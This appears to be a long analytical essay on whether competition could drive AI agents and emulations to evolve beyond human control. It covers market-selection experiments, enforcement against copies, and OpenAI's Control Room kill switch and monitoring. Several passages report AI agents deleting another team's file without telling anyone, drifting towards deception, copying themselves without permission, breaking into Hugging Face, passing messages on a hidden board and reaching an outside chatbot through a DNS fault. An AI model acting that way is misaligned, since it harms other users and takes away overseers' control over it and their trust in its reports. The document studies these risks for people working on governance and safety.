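Some kinds of cheating might help a model to spread. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. Whoever gave the order would see the extra space, while the other team would lose its file. In the hen house, too, the best layers succeeded partly by harming their companions.

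Boudry claims that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its future spread. This seems too strong. Customers recommend and renew the products that impress them, and developers use human approval to train the next version. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which training models to win approval made them flatter people at the expense of accuracy. A model's flattery can be copied into its successors even if the model doesn't want anything.

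Developers can also select against deception. Boudry writes that when a model appears to deceive people, AI companies invariably retrain it and select against the behaviour in later releases. He adds that models have scored better over time on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He cites Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

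This is what Boudry and Friederich mean by domestication. But developers can select only against faults their tests detect, and retraining a model may delay its release. A company that regularly accepted delays that its rivals avoided would be in the position of Bostrom's protective power.

### Experiments on evolving agents

Pilgrim and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence that market competition can change AI agents without anyone planning the result. They put 20 agents in a simulated market for 25 rounds. In each round, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave.

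Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other did not fine mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent produced. The experimenters removed agents that went bankrupt. To replace each one, they picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". In a third, neutral condition, they removed two agents at random each round and also chose parents at random. They ran each condition ten times.

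| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there penalised right answers. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and were right more often. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Charging for tokens eliminated the written working, and accuracy fell as a result. Successful prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents could not have planned this change, because they never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory.

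The neutral condition, which had no selection, matters because Claude's rewriting was not random mutation. Accuracy rose by 29 points there, although with only ten runs this could be chance. It rose by 57 points in the market with fines, so perhaps half of the increase came from how Claude tends to rewrite prompts. In the market that charged for tokens, selection worked against the same tendency, which makes the fall to 10% more impressive. Selection was probably still under way in that market, because an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer and the average agent was still using 160.

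Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would have to be programmed or emerge over thousands of generations of blind selection. In this experiment, about 50 replacements in a population of 20 were enough to ruin accuracy. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder. But selection only brought out Claude's existing ability to answer without thinking, which is closer to sorting than to the evolution of a new drive. The experimenters also wrote the rules for bankruptcy and replacement. A real company would soon notice that 90% of its sums were wrong, though it might not notice a similar decline in advice that nobody checks.

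Experiments in which agents compete directly have had mixed results. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a game of giving for ten generations, with the more successful half surviving each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, increased unreliably with Gemini 1.5 and decreased with GPT-4o. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which cooperative strategies usually came to dominate populations that began evenly mixed. These results suggest that competition does not always favour selfish agents, at least while the underlying models lean towards cooperation.

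In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against one another for contracts and could revise their own strategies. They drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed, and they won bids without becoming more capable. Because each agent changed itself, this drift was learning under competitive pressure, not selection among agents. It is still a problem for anyone relying on slow evolution to give developers time to react.

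How agents compete also matters. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive, even under moderate pressure. When all the agents survived and competed only for mates, there were no attacks. The agents had not been trained for either situation, so they were probably drawing on human writing about each. The experiment therefore shows more about how agents respond to a rule than about how they evolve under one.

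Real users choose models as well as prompts. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users of AI assistants, where less successful users copy the model and general instructions of more successful ones. With moderate selection and occasional random changes, no combination of model and instructions takes over completely, and the mix keeps fluctuating around a typical state. A simulation like this could predict which models would spread, but confirming the predictions would require records of real users' choices.

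### What would put selection beyond anyone's control

Competition between developers could put AI systems under selection without any AI escaping. Müller and colleagues point out that a company may select for docility while social media platforms select the same models for engagement and criminals select them for attacks. Boudry compares this to the work of many breeders, which is how most dogs and crops developed, and he thinks that varied tastes make it less likely that one dangerous type will prevail. He is right that none of this selection is blind. But it can still lead to a result that almost no one would have chosen, such as the wrong answers in the market that charged for tokens, and that is all Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future requires.

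The other route is for AI systems to "go feral", as Boudry and Friederich put it, by copying themselves without human permission. Both sides of the debate consider this dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world with plentiful resources began to reproduce without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps.

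Copying alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions. Most computer viruses copy themselves without changing, so they hardly evolve. Feral agents would also need heritable differences, such as edited prompts or retrained weights, that helped some get more computing power than others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get test answers, and nothing suggests they left descendants.

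Models with public weights make several of these steps easier, because anyone can run and alter them, and their developers can't withdraw them. InternetUA reports that such models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the worst results for cheating in Gray Swan's test, though two closed models had worse results.

Once feral agents were evolving, removing only some of them would favour those that were hardest to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. But he concedes that the agents would be very hard to eradicate and supports a ban on releasing them.

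Developers could also give up control gradually, by letting AIs decide which successors receive resources. Harris's model assumes that humans keep making this decision. If they stopped, Boudry and Friederich expect that intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That might prevent uncontrolled evolution, but the AIs would then be the breeders, and several groups of them might compete.

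*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for regulators to have a measurable test of when a deployed system has become able to evolve. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go much further, recommending that the reproduction of AI systems remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. No government has such control today, and a national government could not impose it on developers abroad.

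## Whether a central government could enforce rules on emulations and AI agents

To control the reproduction of AI systems as fully as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend, a government would have to notice when an agent broke a rule, identify that agent among perhaps thousands of identical copies, and then stop all the copies. Its enforcers would have to stay loyal and keep pace with agents that may think far faster than people. Writers have discussed the same problems for longer in the case of emulations.

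Enforcing rules on emulations and AI agents would be easiest for a world government, because no rival could shelter those who broke them. If even a world government could not enforce the rules, a singleton is not sufficient to control evolution.

### Catching copies faster than they multiply

Suppose a world government bans a lineage of emulations that doubles every day, and its police catch each copy with probability p per day. On average, each copy today leaves 2(1 − p) copies tomorrow, so the lineage shrinks only if p exceeds one half. If it starts with 1,000 copies and the police catch 60% a day, about one copy remains after 30 days. If they catch 40% a day, there are about 237,000.

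The threshold depends on how fast the lineage copies itself:

| Time the lineage takes to double | Share of copies the police must catch each day |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.3% |
| 7 days | 9.4% |
| 1 day | 50% |
| 6 hours | 94% |
| 1 hour | all but one in 17 million |

If the fastest lineage doubles every hour, police who made hourly rounds would need to catch only half its copies each time to keep it from growing. So the police have to work as fast as the lineage copies itself, and human officers could hardly do that at this rate.

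Enforcement is also more likely to succeed if it starts early. If the police catch 40% of copies a day, a lineage that starts with one copy still has a 44% chance of dying out through luck, but a lineage that starts with ten has a chance of only about 1 in 3,300.

These figures assume that all copies are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 990 of the 1,000 are careless and the police catch 70% of them a day, but the other ten hide better and the police catch only 40% of them a day. The total falls to about 60 after eight days, which would look like success. By the thirtieth day it is nearly 2,400, and almost all of them descend from the ten that hid better. But identical copies probably hide in similar ways, so finding one may show the police where to look for the rest.

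A lineage could also survive after the government stops every running copy. A stored copy uses no electricity and does nothing a monitor could notice, but somebody could restart it years later, so the government would have to keep detecting copies at the same rate permanently.

### Counting computers instead of minds

A government is much more likely to succeed if it controls hardware, because a copy can't run without a computer. Suppose the banned lineage has 10,000 hidden machines that can each run one copy. Starting from a single copy, it fills them within 14 days and then stops growing. If the police find and confiscate 10% of the machines each day, only about 420 are left after another 30 days. The same detection rate would be hopeless against a lineage that could keep doubling freely. If the lineage obtains 100 new machines a day, it settles at about 1,000. The result depends on how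 quickly the lineage can get machines, which a government can influence through chip factories, sales records and the electricity supply.

Large numbers of fast emulations might also be hard to hide. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applies standard economics and physics to a world of cheap emulations and expects most of them to live in a few dense, hot cities, with cooling pipes taking up roughly half the volume. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet without noticeable delays. A secret site far from the cities would therefore suit solitary work better than work that needs constant contact with others.

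But Hanson also expects the economy to double every few weeks. If the number of computers doubled every month, a register that was complete in March would be missing half of all computers in April. He concludes that strong global coordination could limit copying, but that the surveillance it required would be hard to manage.

### The profit in breaking a copying limit

The surveillance needed to enforce a limit depends on how much people gain by breaking it. The bioethicist James Hughes disliked Hanson's forecast that copying would push wages down to subsistence, and the two argued about remedies by email. In the published exchange, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), they consider laws that would serve some of the same purposes as Bostrom's taxes and subsidies. Hughes suggests a maximum working week of 50 hours and a rule that emulations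 spend at least 30% of their processing time on unpaid activities that enrich their own lives.

Hanson replies that the law could keep wages far above the cost of running an emulation only by preventing most possible emulations from existing. In his example, hardware for one emulation costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. An emulation starting a business that needs 10,000 workers would pay $1,000,000 a year to hire them legally. If he secretly made 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers.

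A human employer who pays illegal wages risks being reported by a worker. John's copies presumably want the business to succeed as much as he does, so they are unlikely to complain. To detect this, the police would have to either inspect every computer that could run an emulation at a reasonable cost, or know how many workers each product requires and investigate firms that seem to manage with fewer.

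Fines alone would have to be very large. John saves $990,000 a year, so if inspectors had a 10% chance of catching him each year, the fine would have to exceed $9.9 million to make the scheme unprofitable. A business of that size might be unable to pay it. Hanson found it hard to imagine that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, or from about $1 a year to $10 in his example.

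Hughes answers that the cost of enforcement can fall. He broke the speed limit every day on his way to work but got only two tickets in ten years, because catching most speeders would take perhaps ten times as many traffic police. With a tracker in every car, the state could fine everyone automatically, and voters would have to decide what speed limit they really wanted. With emulations too, he expects that as surveillance gets cheaper, the public can choose how much of it to accept in exchange for safety.

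That is a fair answer about cost, but a tracker in a car reports one number, while an inspector looking for hidden emulations has to know what every powerful computer is doing. Hanson and Hughes also disagree about whether the limit is worth enforcing. Hanson counts the creation of people with lives worth living as a moral good, so he sees preventing vast numbers of emulations as a serious loss. Hughes thinks that people who don't yet exist have no rights.

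Elections would give emulations another reason to copy themselves. If every emulation had a vote, a faction could win by copying its members the day before the election. Hughes wondered about a parliament with one chamber based on personalities and another based on bodies. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might be feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Either way, a democratic government would need a reliable register of copies to hold an election.

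### Shulman's superorganisms

This inspection requires police the government can trust. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that emulations would make such police much easier to produce. He expects competition to favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

The main economic advantage of superorganisms is that they can copy and delete members freely. People work much better when they are rested and interested. A superorganism could save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape deletion.

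A second advantage, which could matter more over time, is that a superorganism could try different methods of education on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best result as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, although most changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. A superorganism could also profit from its improvements without patents or copyright, because its members would not make unlicensed copies of themselves.

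Once copying had pushed wages down to the cost of computing, even a modest productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid other emulations for the hardware they needed to live. A country could forbid this, but its economy would grow more slowly than those of countries that allowed it. Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

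Few people may be willing to live like this, but one willing person could be copied billions of times. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Somebody who thinks deletion is death might still accept it for a cause, as a soldier does.

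### A police force copied from one mind

A government could use the same method to staff its police. It would examine a candidate emulation through psychological tests, staged temptations and direct observation of its software, and save the version that passed. Every officer would be a copy of that version. A fresh copy would replace each officer after a short period of work, before their views could change. Shulman thinks there could be one officer for every other resident.

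Such a force could enforce limits on copying without any human reading private records. Hanson describes police "spurs", short-lived copies that study private information and report only the violations they find. A spur that found no violations would end without telling anyone what it had seen.

If every resident had its own officer running at the same speed, policing would take half of all computing power. A singleton could sustain this, but a state with rivals would fall behind. Officers would also have to run fast enough to keep up with the residents they watched. An emulation at 1,000 times human speed lives through nearly six weeks in one of our hours, so a human inspector who looked in once a day would see it about once every three years of its time. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so fast officers would be expensive, but no more so than the fast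 residents they watched.

Restarting officers from a saved state keeps them loyal but also prevents them from learning. An offender who found a way to deceive one officer could use the same trick on all the others, every day, until somebody changed the template. Each change would require new tests, and any flaw they missed would be in every officer, as with Forethought's identical nightwatchmen. A force drawn from several templates would be harder to deceive all at once, but each template would need its own tests.

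Shulman writes that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. The result depends on who chooses the template and what they test it for. Officers selected for refusing unlawful orders in staged situations could restrain the rulers as well as the public, but rulers who controlled the tests could select for obedience to themselves. Today's dictators depend on soldiers and police who may refuse to shoot, and this technique would remove that danger.

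### Hanson's reply

In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that superorganisms would come to dominate. Both evolution and human organisations achieve much more value sharing on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain share more values than the members of a species, and a team shares more than a nation. If values were easy to share, large groups should already share more of them. Hanson thinks values are probably not a small file that one could copy unchanged into every part of a large system. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may come to value different things, and finding and removing the differences could take a great deal of effort.

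Starting every worker from one saved mind would also slow innovation. Copies that learned different jobs would diverge, and it may be impossible to merge what they learned back into one mind. The copy that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might make them less mentally agile.

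Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to die when it could no longer pay for them. Farmers have long lived on roughly these terms, and starved if they couldn't feed themselves from their land. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of other people, and applying the same rights among copies of one person would cost little more.

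A reader's comment on the post points out that emulations with shared values wouldn't necessarily sacrifice themselves for one another. They wouldn't if they all believed that the individual came first, or if they were all psychopaths.

Hanson's objections are strong against a superorganism that runs the whole economy, but much weaker against a police force. He concedes that all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a little. Policing could be one of those jobs. A world with thousands of varied lineages and a single lineage of police would be consistent with nearly everything he says about specialisation, and it would still be a singleton if nobody could overrule the police.

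His alternative needs enforcement too. An emulation that agreed to end its life when its money ran out might change its mind, and somebody would have to hold it to the contract. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, might share legal liability. Police would then need to identify only the clan, not the copy. Members would have a reason to watch one another, somewhat as worker bees do, and they would know better than outsiders how a copy of themselves might cheat. But collective liability would not deter a clan whose members all gained from the offence, as John Smith's copies did. It would also give clans a reason to frame a rival by stealing a copy of one of its members and having that copy commit a crime.

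Duettmann (2025), in *Skim the Manual*, takes a position close to Hanson's for a political reason. A single dominant power can break the rules of voluntary cooperation without fearing a response, while several powers can check one another. Duettmann would leave each decision at the smallest scale that can handle it. This is a good argument against giving one police force more work than necessary, but it doesn't help with a rule against copying, because one jurisdiction that declined to enforce the rule could supply copies to all the others.

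### Halting a model on its developer's own computers

AI developers already police large numbers of copies on their own machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out how the company contains, tests and monitors its models from training to public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of the company deciding to stop it.

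Under OpenAI's Control Room system, each job needs permission every time it asks a model for more output. When monitors flag a job, they send its number to Control Room, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until service resumes. Because OpenAI controls the computers, it doesn't have to find the copies one by one, which matters when it combines 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, as it did with the Navier–Stokes equations.

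Noticing a breach and deciding what to do about it have taken much longer. Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used an internal service for software packages as a message board, although the company had meant to isolate them from each other. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not seem to know about the board and until then had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Monitoring has since improved. In September, an agent in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours before anyone stopped it.

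A lineage that doubled daily would grow by only about 7% during a delay of two and a half hours. But an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 35 seconds as almost ten hours, and two and a half hours as more than three months.

The monitoring takes extra computing power, but far fewer resources than one officer per resident would. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show its real motives. The monitors rely partly on that reasoning, so they have weaker evidence than Shulman's examiners, who are supposed to read loyalties directly from the software.

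Containment also loosens as a model comes into use. Employees try a new model on real work before its release, when it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI depends more on the model behaving as intended. After release, investigators also look for customers who train an imitation on a model's answers, 日本時事新聞 reports. Such an imitation runs on somebody else's computers, where OpenAI's switch has no effect.

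### Agents that anyone can run

A government with authority over OpenAI could order it to stop running a model. Nobody could carry out a similar order for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the Chinese company Moonshot made its weights public in November 2026 and can't recall the copies people have stored. The government would have to search for those copies, or for the computers that run them.

A central government could require each agent to carry an identifier that links it to a person or company. Banks, shops and websites could then refuse to deal with agents that had none, making it hard for them to earn money or rent computers. Copying complicates this. If the secret key that proves an agent's identity is stored in its own files, every copy has the key and looks like the original. The key would have to stay in the hardware, or a registry would have to issue a new one for each copy. Even then, identifiers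 would do little to stop agents that break into computers instead of renting them, as OpenAI's did in July.

Liability gives somebody a reason to prevent harm. The European Union's product liability directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product whose manufacturer must pay for the damage that defects cause. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some publishers of free models would owe nothing. Making developers pay for harm done by any copy of their models would resemble Hanson's clan liability, but it is harder to justify when strangers have retrained the copy. An agent that had escaped from its owner would have no assets worth suing for.

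A government could register computers without knowing what an agent is or who made it. The European Union's AI Act already makes developers notify regulators when training a general-purpose model uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. That rule counts models when they are made, but one model may later run as millions of copies. To limit copies, a government would have to register the computers that run models and make operators report what they were running. That is practical for large models, which need specialised chips in data centres. But small models can run on a laptop, and registering laptops would meet far more resistance.

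People who value free software would resist too. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* argues that government licensing of emulation copies would end free software and open hardware, since any computer outside the government's control could run an unlicensed copy. The reader expects licensing to produce either a majority of copies without rights or a huge illegal underworld that the state represses brutally. The claim about free software is too sweeping for today's AI agents, because a rule that covered only large data centres would not affect most free software. But the rule would have to cover more machines as smaller computers became able to run dangerous models.

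A national government would also face what Hanson called "free wage zones", where employers could run as many copies as they liked at any wage. A company that couldn't register its agents in one country could run them in another and sell their work over the internet. Hanson and Hughes, who disagreed about nearly everything else, agreed that limits on copying would need global governance.

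## Whether independent powers could restrain competition by agreement

Limits on copying would need global governance, which doesn't have to mean a world government. Assadi lists three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a strong defensive advantage.

Bostrom's argument depends on some rival choosing faster growth, which an agreement would rule out. In the earlier example, the power that protected its eudaemonic agents would keep its share of the world's wealth if its rival adopted the same policy, because both would then grow at 4.5% a year.

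Each power could still gain by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, and the gain depends on how long the breach goes unnoticed. A power that secretly grew at 5% for ten years would end up only about 5% larger than its partner. But if cheating let an emulation economy double every month instead of every two months, it would be eight times as large as its partner after six months.

### A lower bound on the risk

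Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose each condition has a 30% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail. The chance that none holds is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The table gives the result for other invented figures.

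| Chance of each condition, if the earlier ones fail | Lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

These are lower bounds because a condition can hold without competition being controlled. A world government, for example, might never try to control it, or might try and fail.

The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. Someone who agrees with Millidge that competition can produce recognisable values might doubt this. If there were a 20% chance that competition led to a future people would have chosen anyway, the 34% would fall to about 27%. The figures also leave out the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses power to uncontrolled AI systems first. Assadi adjusts for this by multiplying by the probability that neither happens, so a 10% risk would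 reduce 34% to 31%.

Treating the conditions as independent misuses the formula. If the world never forms a government, that may be because its powers are bad at cooperating. The chance of strong coordination might then be 10% instead of 30%, which raises the bound to 44%. Each condition also has to start early enough and last long enough to matter, so 30% may be too high for an agreement that has to hold for thousands of years.

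Assadi uses the formula to show how confident somebody must be to dismiss the risk, and doesn't defend any particular figures. To get the bound below 1%, they would have to give each condition a chance of nearly 80%, or be 99% sure of one of them.

### Defence without agreement

A community that nobody can conquer can preserve its way of life without an agreement with its rivals. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders. Farmers took most good land on the continents from hunter-gatherers, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach remote islands. The islanders could therefore keep hunting and gathering, although this would have been a disadvantage on the mainland. Better ships ended that protection, so a community can rely on a defensive advantage only if the advantage survives changes in technology.

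Nuclear weapons give some states similar protection today. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. A cheap way of blocking missiles could remove this protection, and Assadi suggests that the first nuclear power to have one might conquer the world. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will completely separate groups of galaxies, and patient settlers like Shulman's Eudaimonians could then safely stop competing.

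Defence protects only what a community already holds and can keep others out of. A country with perfect defences would still suffer if its neighbours damaged the atmosphere, and it couldn't stop them from claiming empty stars. Independent powers need an agreement to deal with problems like these.

### Three agreements

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture or a fishery will ruin it unless a state manages it or divides it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had avoided such ruin without either remedy. One was the fishing community of Alanya, Turkey, where competition for the best sites had turned violent by the early 1970s.

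In Assadi's account of the solution, the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered sites, far enough apart that boats at one didn't reduce the catch at the next. They drew lots for their starting sites, then moved along one site each day. Over the year, each fisher had a turn at the good sites and the bad ones.

The fishers monitored one another, and the rotation made this easy. Suppose the best site yields 100 kilograms of fish a day and the worst yields 20. A fisher due at the worst site could catch 80 kilograms more by going to the best one, but the fisher whose turn it was there had the most to lose and would be present to notice. One good catch also would not make the cheat strong enough to ignore everyone else.

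Alanya is weaker evidence about great powers than it seems. The fishers ran their own system, but they lived under the Turkish state, which would presumably have stopped any of them from seizing the whole fishery by force.

The governments that agreed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the ozone treaty, had no such state above them. They agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments report their own production and trade, but scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

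Cheating saved foam makers some money but gave no country power over another. Substitutes were available, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. The treaty also restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which gave them a reason to join. The scientists needed about six years to find the breach, which was soon enough because the ozone layer changes slowly.

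Nuclear inspection has had a more mixed record. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from power stations and laboratories to build a bomb. Most of these countries have never built one, partly because many have a nuclear-armed ally. But during the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme largely at undeclared sites, which inspectors didn't normally visit.

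North Korea's case shows that even successful monitoring may not stop a country from building nuclear weapons. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its statements about its plutonium. In 2003 the country announced that it was leaving the non-proliferation treaty, which allows members to withdraw on three months' notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Other countries knew what it was doing, but the inspectors had no power to stop it, and attacking it risked a terrible war.

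An agreement to restrain competition would probably resemble the nuclear treaty more than the ozone treaty. A power that secretly allowed unlimited copying would gain workers, wealth and perhaps soldiers, which would make it harder to punish.

### Hidden information and weak commitment

Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why even rational powers can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, a war would do 10 worth of damage to each, and both know that the first state would win 60% of the time. The first expects to gain 50 from fighting and the second expects 30. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 to a war.

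Now suppose the first state has a secret weapon and knows that it would win 85% of the time. It expects 75 from a war, but the second state, which still believes the old figure, will offer at most 70. If the first state reveals the weapon, the second may find a defence against it. If the first state says it has a secret weapon but doesn't reveal it, the second may suspect a bluff. The United States has similar difficulty proving that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, because the proof might help an enemy destroy them.

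Cryptography might help by letting a state prove one fact without revealing anything else, but the parties also have to trust the equipment. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that imagined two countries inspecting each other's nuclear warheads. A computer would compare each object with a real warhead and report only "yes" or "no", to protect secrets. Contestants had to write a program that looked correct to expert readers but would accept fakes, letting a country take credit for dismantling weapons it still had. The winning program changed the number of bytes the computer analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

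Even if the parties share all the relevant information, they may not keep their word. If the two states divided the territory 60 to 40, the first might use its larger share to build a stronger army and then demand the rest. The second might therefore prefer to fight at once, before the first grew stronger.

To discourage cheating, each party could deposit money that it would lose if caught, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. If cheating is worth $10 billion and the others have a 50% chance of detecting it, the deposit must exceed $20 billion. This could work for pollution, but it would not deter a state that expected cheating to make it dominant. No deposit would be large enough, and a dominant state might take its money back.

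Some writers expect advanced AI systems to make reliable agreements by showing one another their code and altering themselves so that they can't break a promise. Assadi doubts this will be so easy. If these systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no clearer to them than our brains are to us. Technology could also make deception easier.

How easily powers can reach an agreement depends partly on what they value. People usually value extra wealth less the richer they are. Suppose a power can gamble on a war that gives it 99% of the world's resources with 60% probability and leaves it with 1% otherwise. If its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, it would accept a guaranteed share of as little as about 16% instead. A power that valued every unit of resources equally would demand about 60%. Competition favours powers that keep wanting more however much they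 have, so an agreement should be easier to reach early, before selection has made such powers more common.

### Inspectors who can't carry secrets home

Shulman suggests a way for two distrustful states to inspect each other even if each is staffed by copies of a different emulation. The states could send joint teams, made up of copies from both sides, throughout both territories. A program whose code anyone could read would protect the team members from tampering, and all of them would see the same sensor data. Each member could independently warn the outside world, so neither side could silence the team by corrupting its own copies.

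The inspectors could see military secrets without passing them on, because their messages would be short and public and the countries would regularly restore them to an earlier saved state. A team that sent a single "yes" or "no" each day could transmit only 365 bits a year, about as much as 46 letters of computer text. A country could therefore show inspectors its submarines with little fear that an enemy would learn where they were.

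This would solve much of the problem of hidden information, but only if nobody subverts the program. The 2015 contest shows that experts can read a dishonest program without noticing the trick. A member could also raise a false alarm to provoke a dispute, so outsiders would need a way to check it.

Inspection alone does less to make the parties keep their commitments. It gives the others earlier warning of a breach, when they may still be strong enough to respond, but they must also be willing to. Shulman allows for this by having the joint teams enforce the agreement as well, which makes the arrangement more like a single government's police force.

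### Common limits on AI

AI companies now say they need an agreement of this kind. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed that developers use a measure called perplexity to set common limits on their models. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At each point, the model gives some probability p to the token that comes next. The *loss* is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity for new models.

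Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, though these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

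Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but objected to relying on such figures for a limit. Loss measures only what a model learns from predicting text. It doesn't capture what the model learns in a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success.

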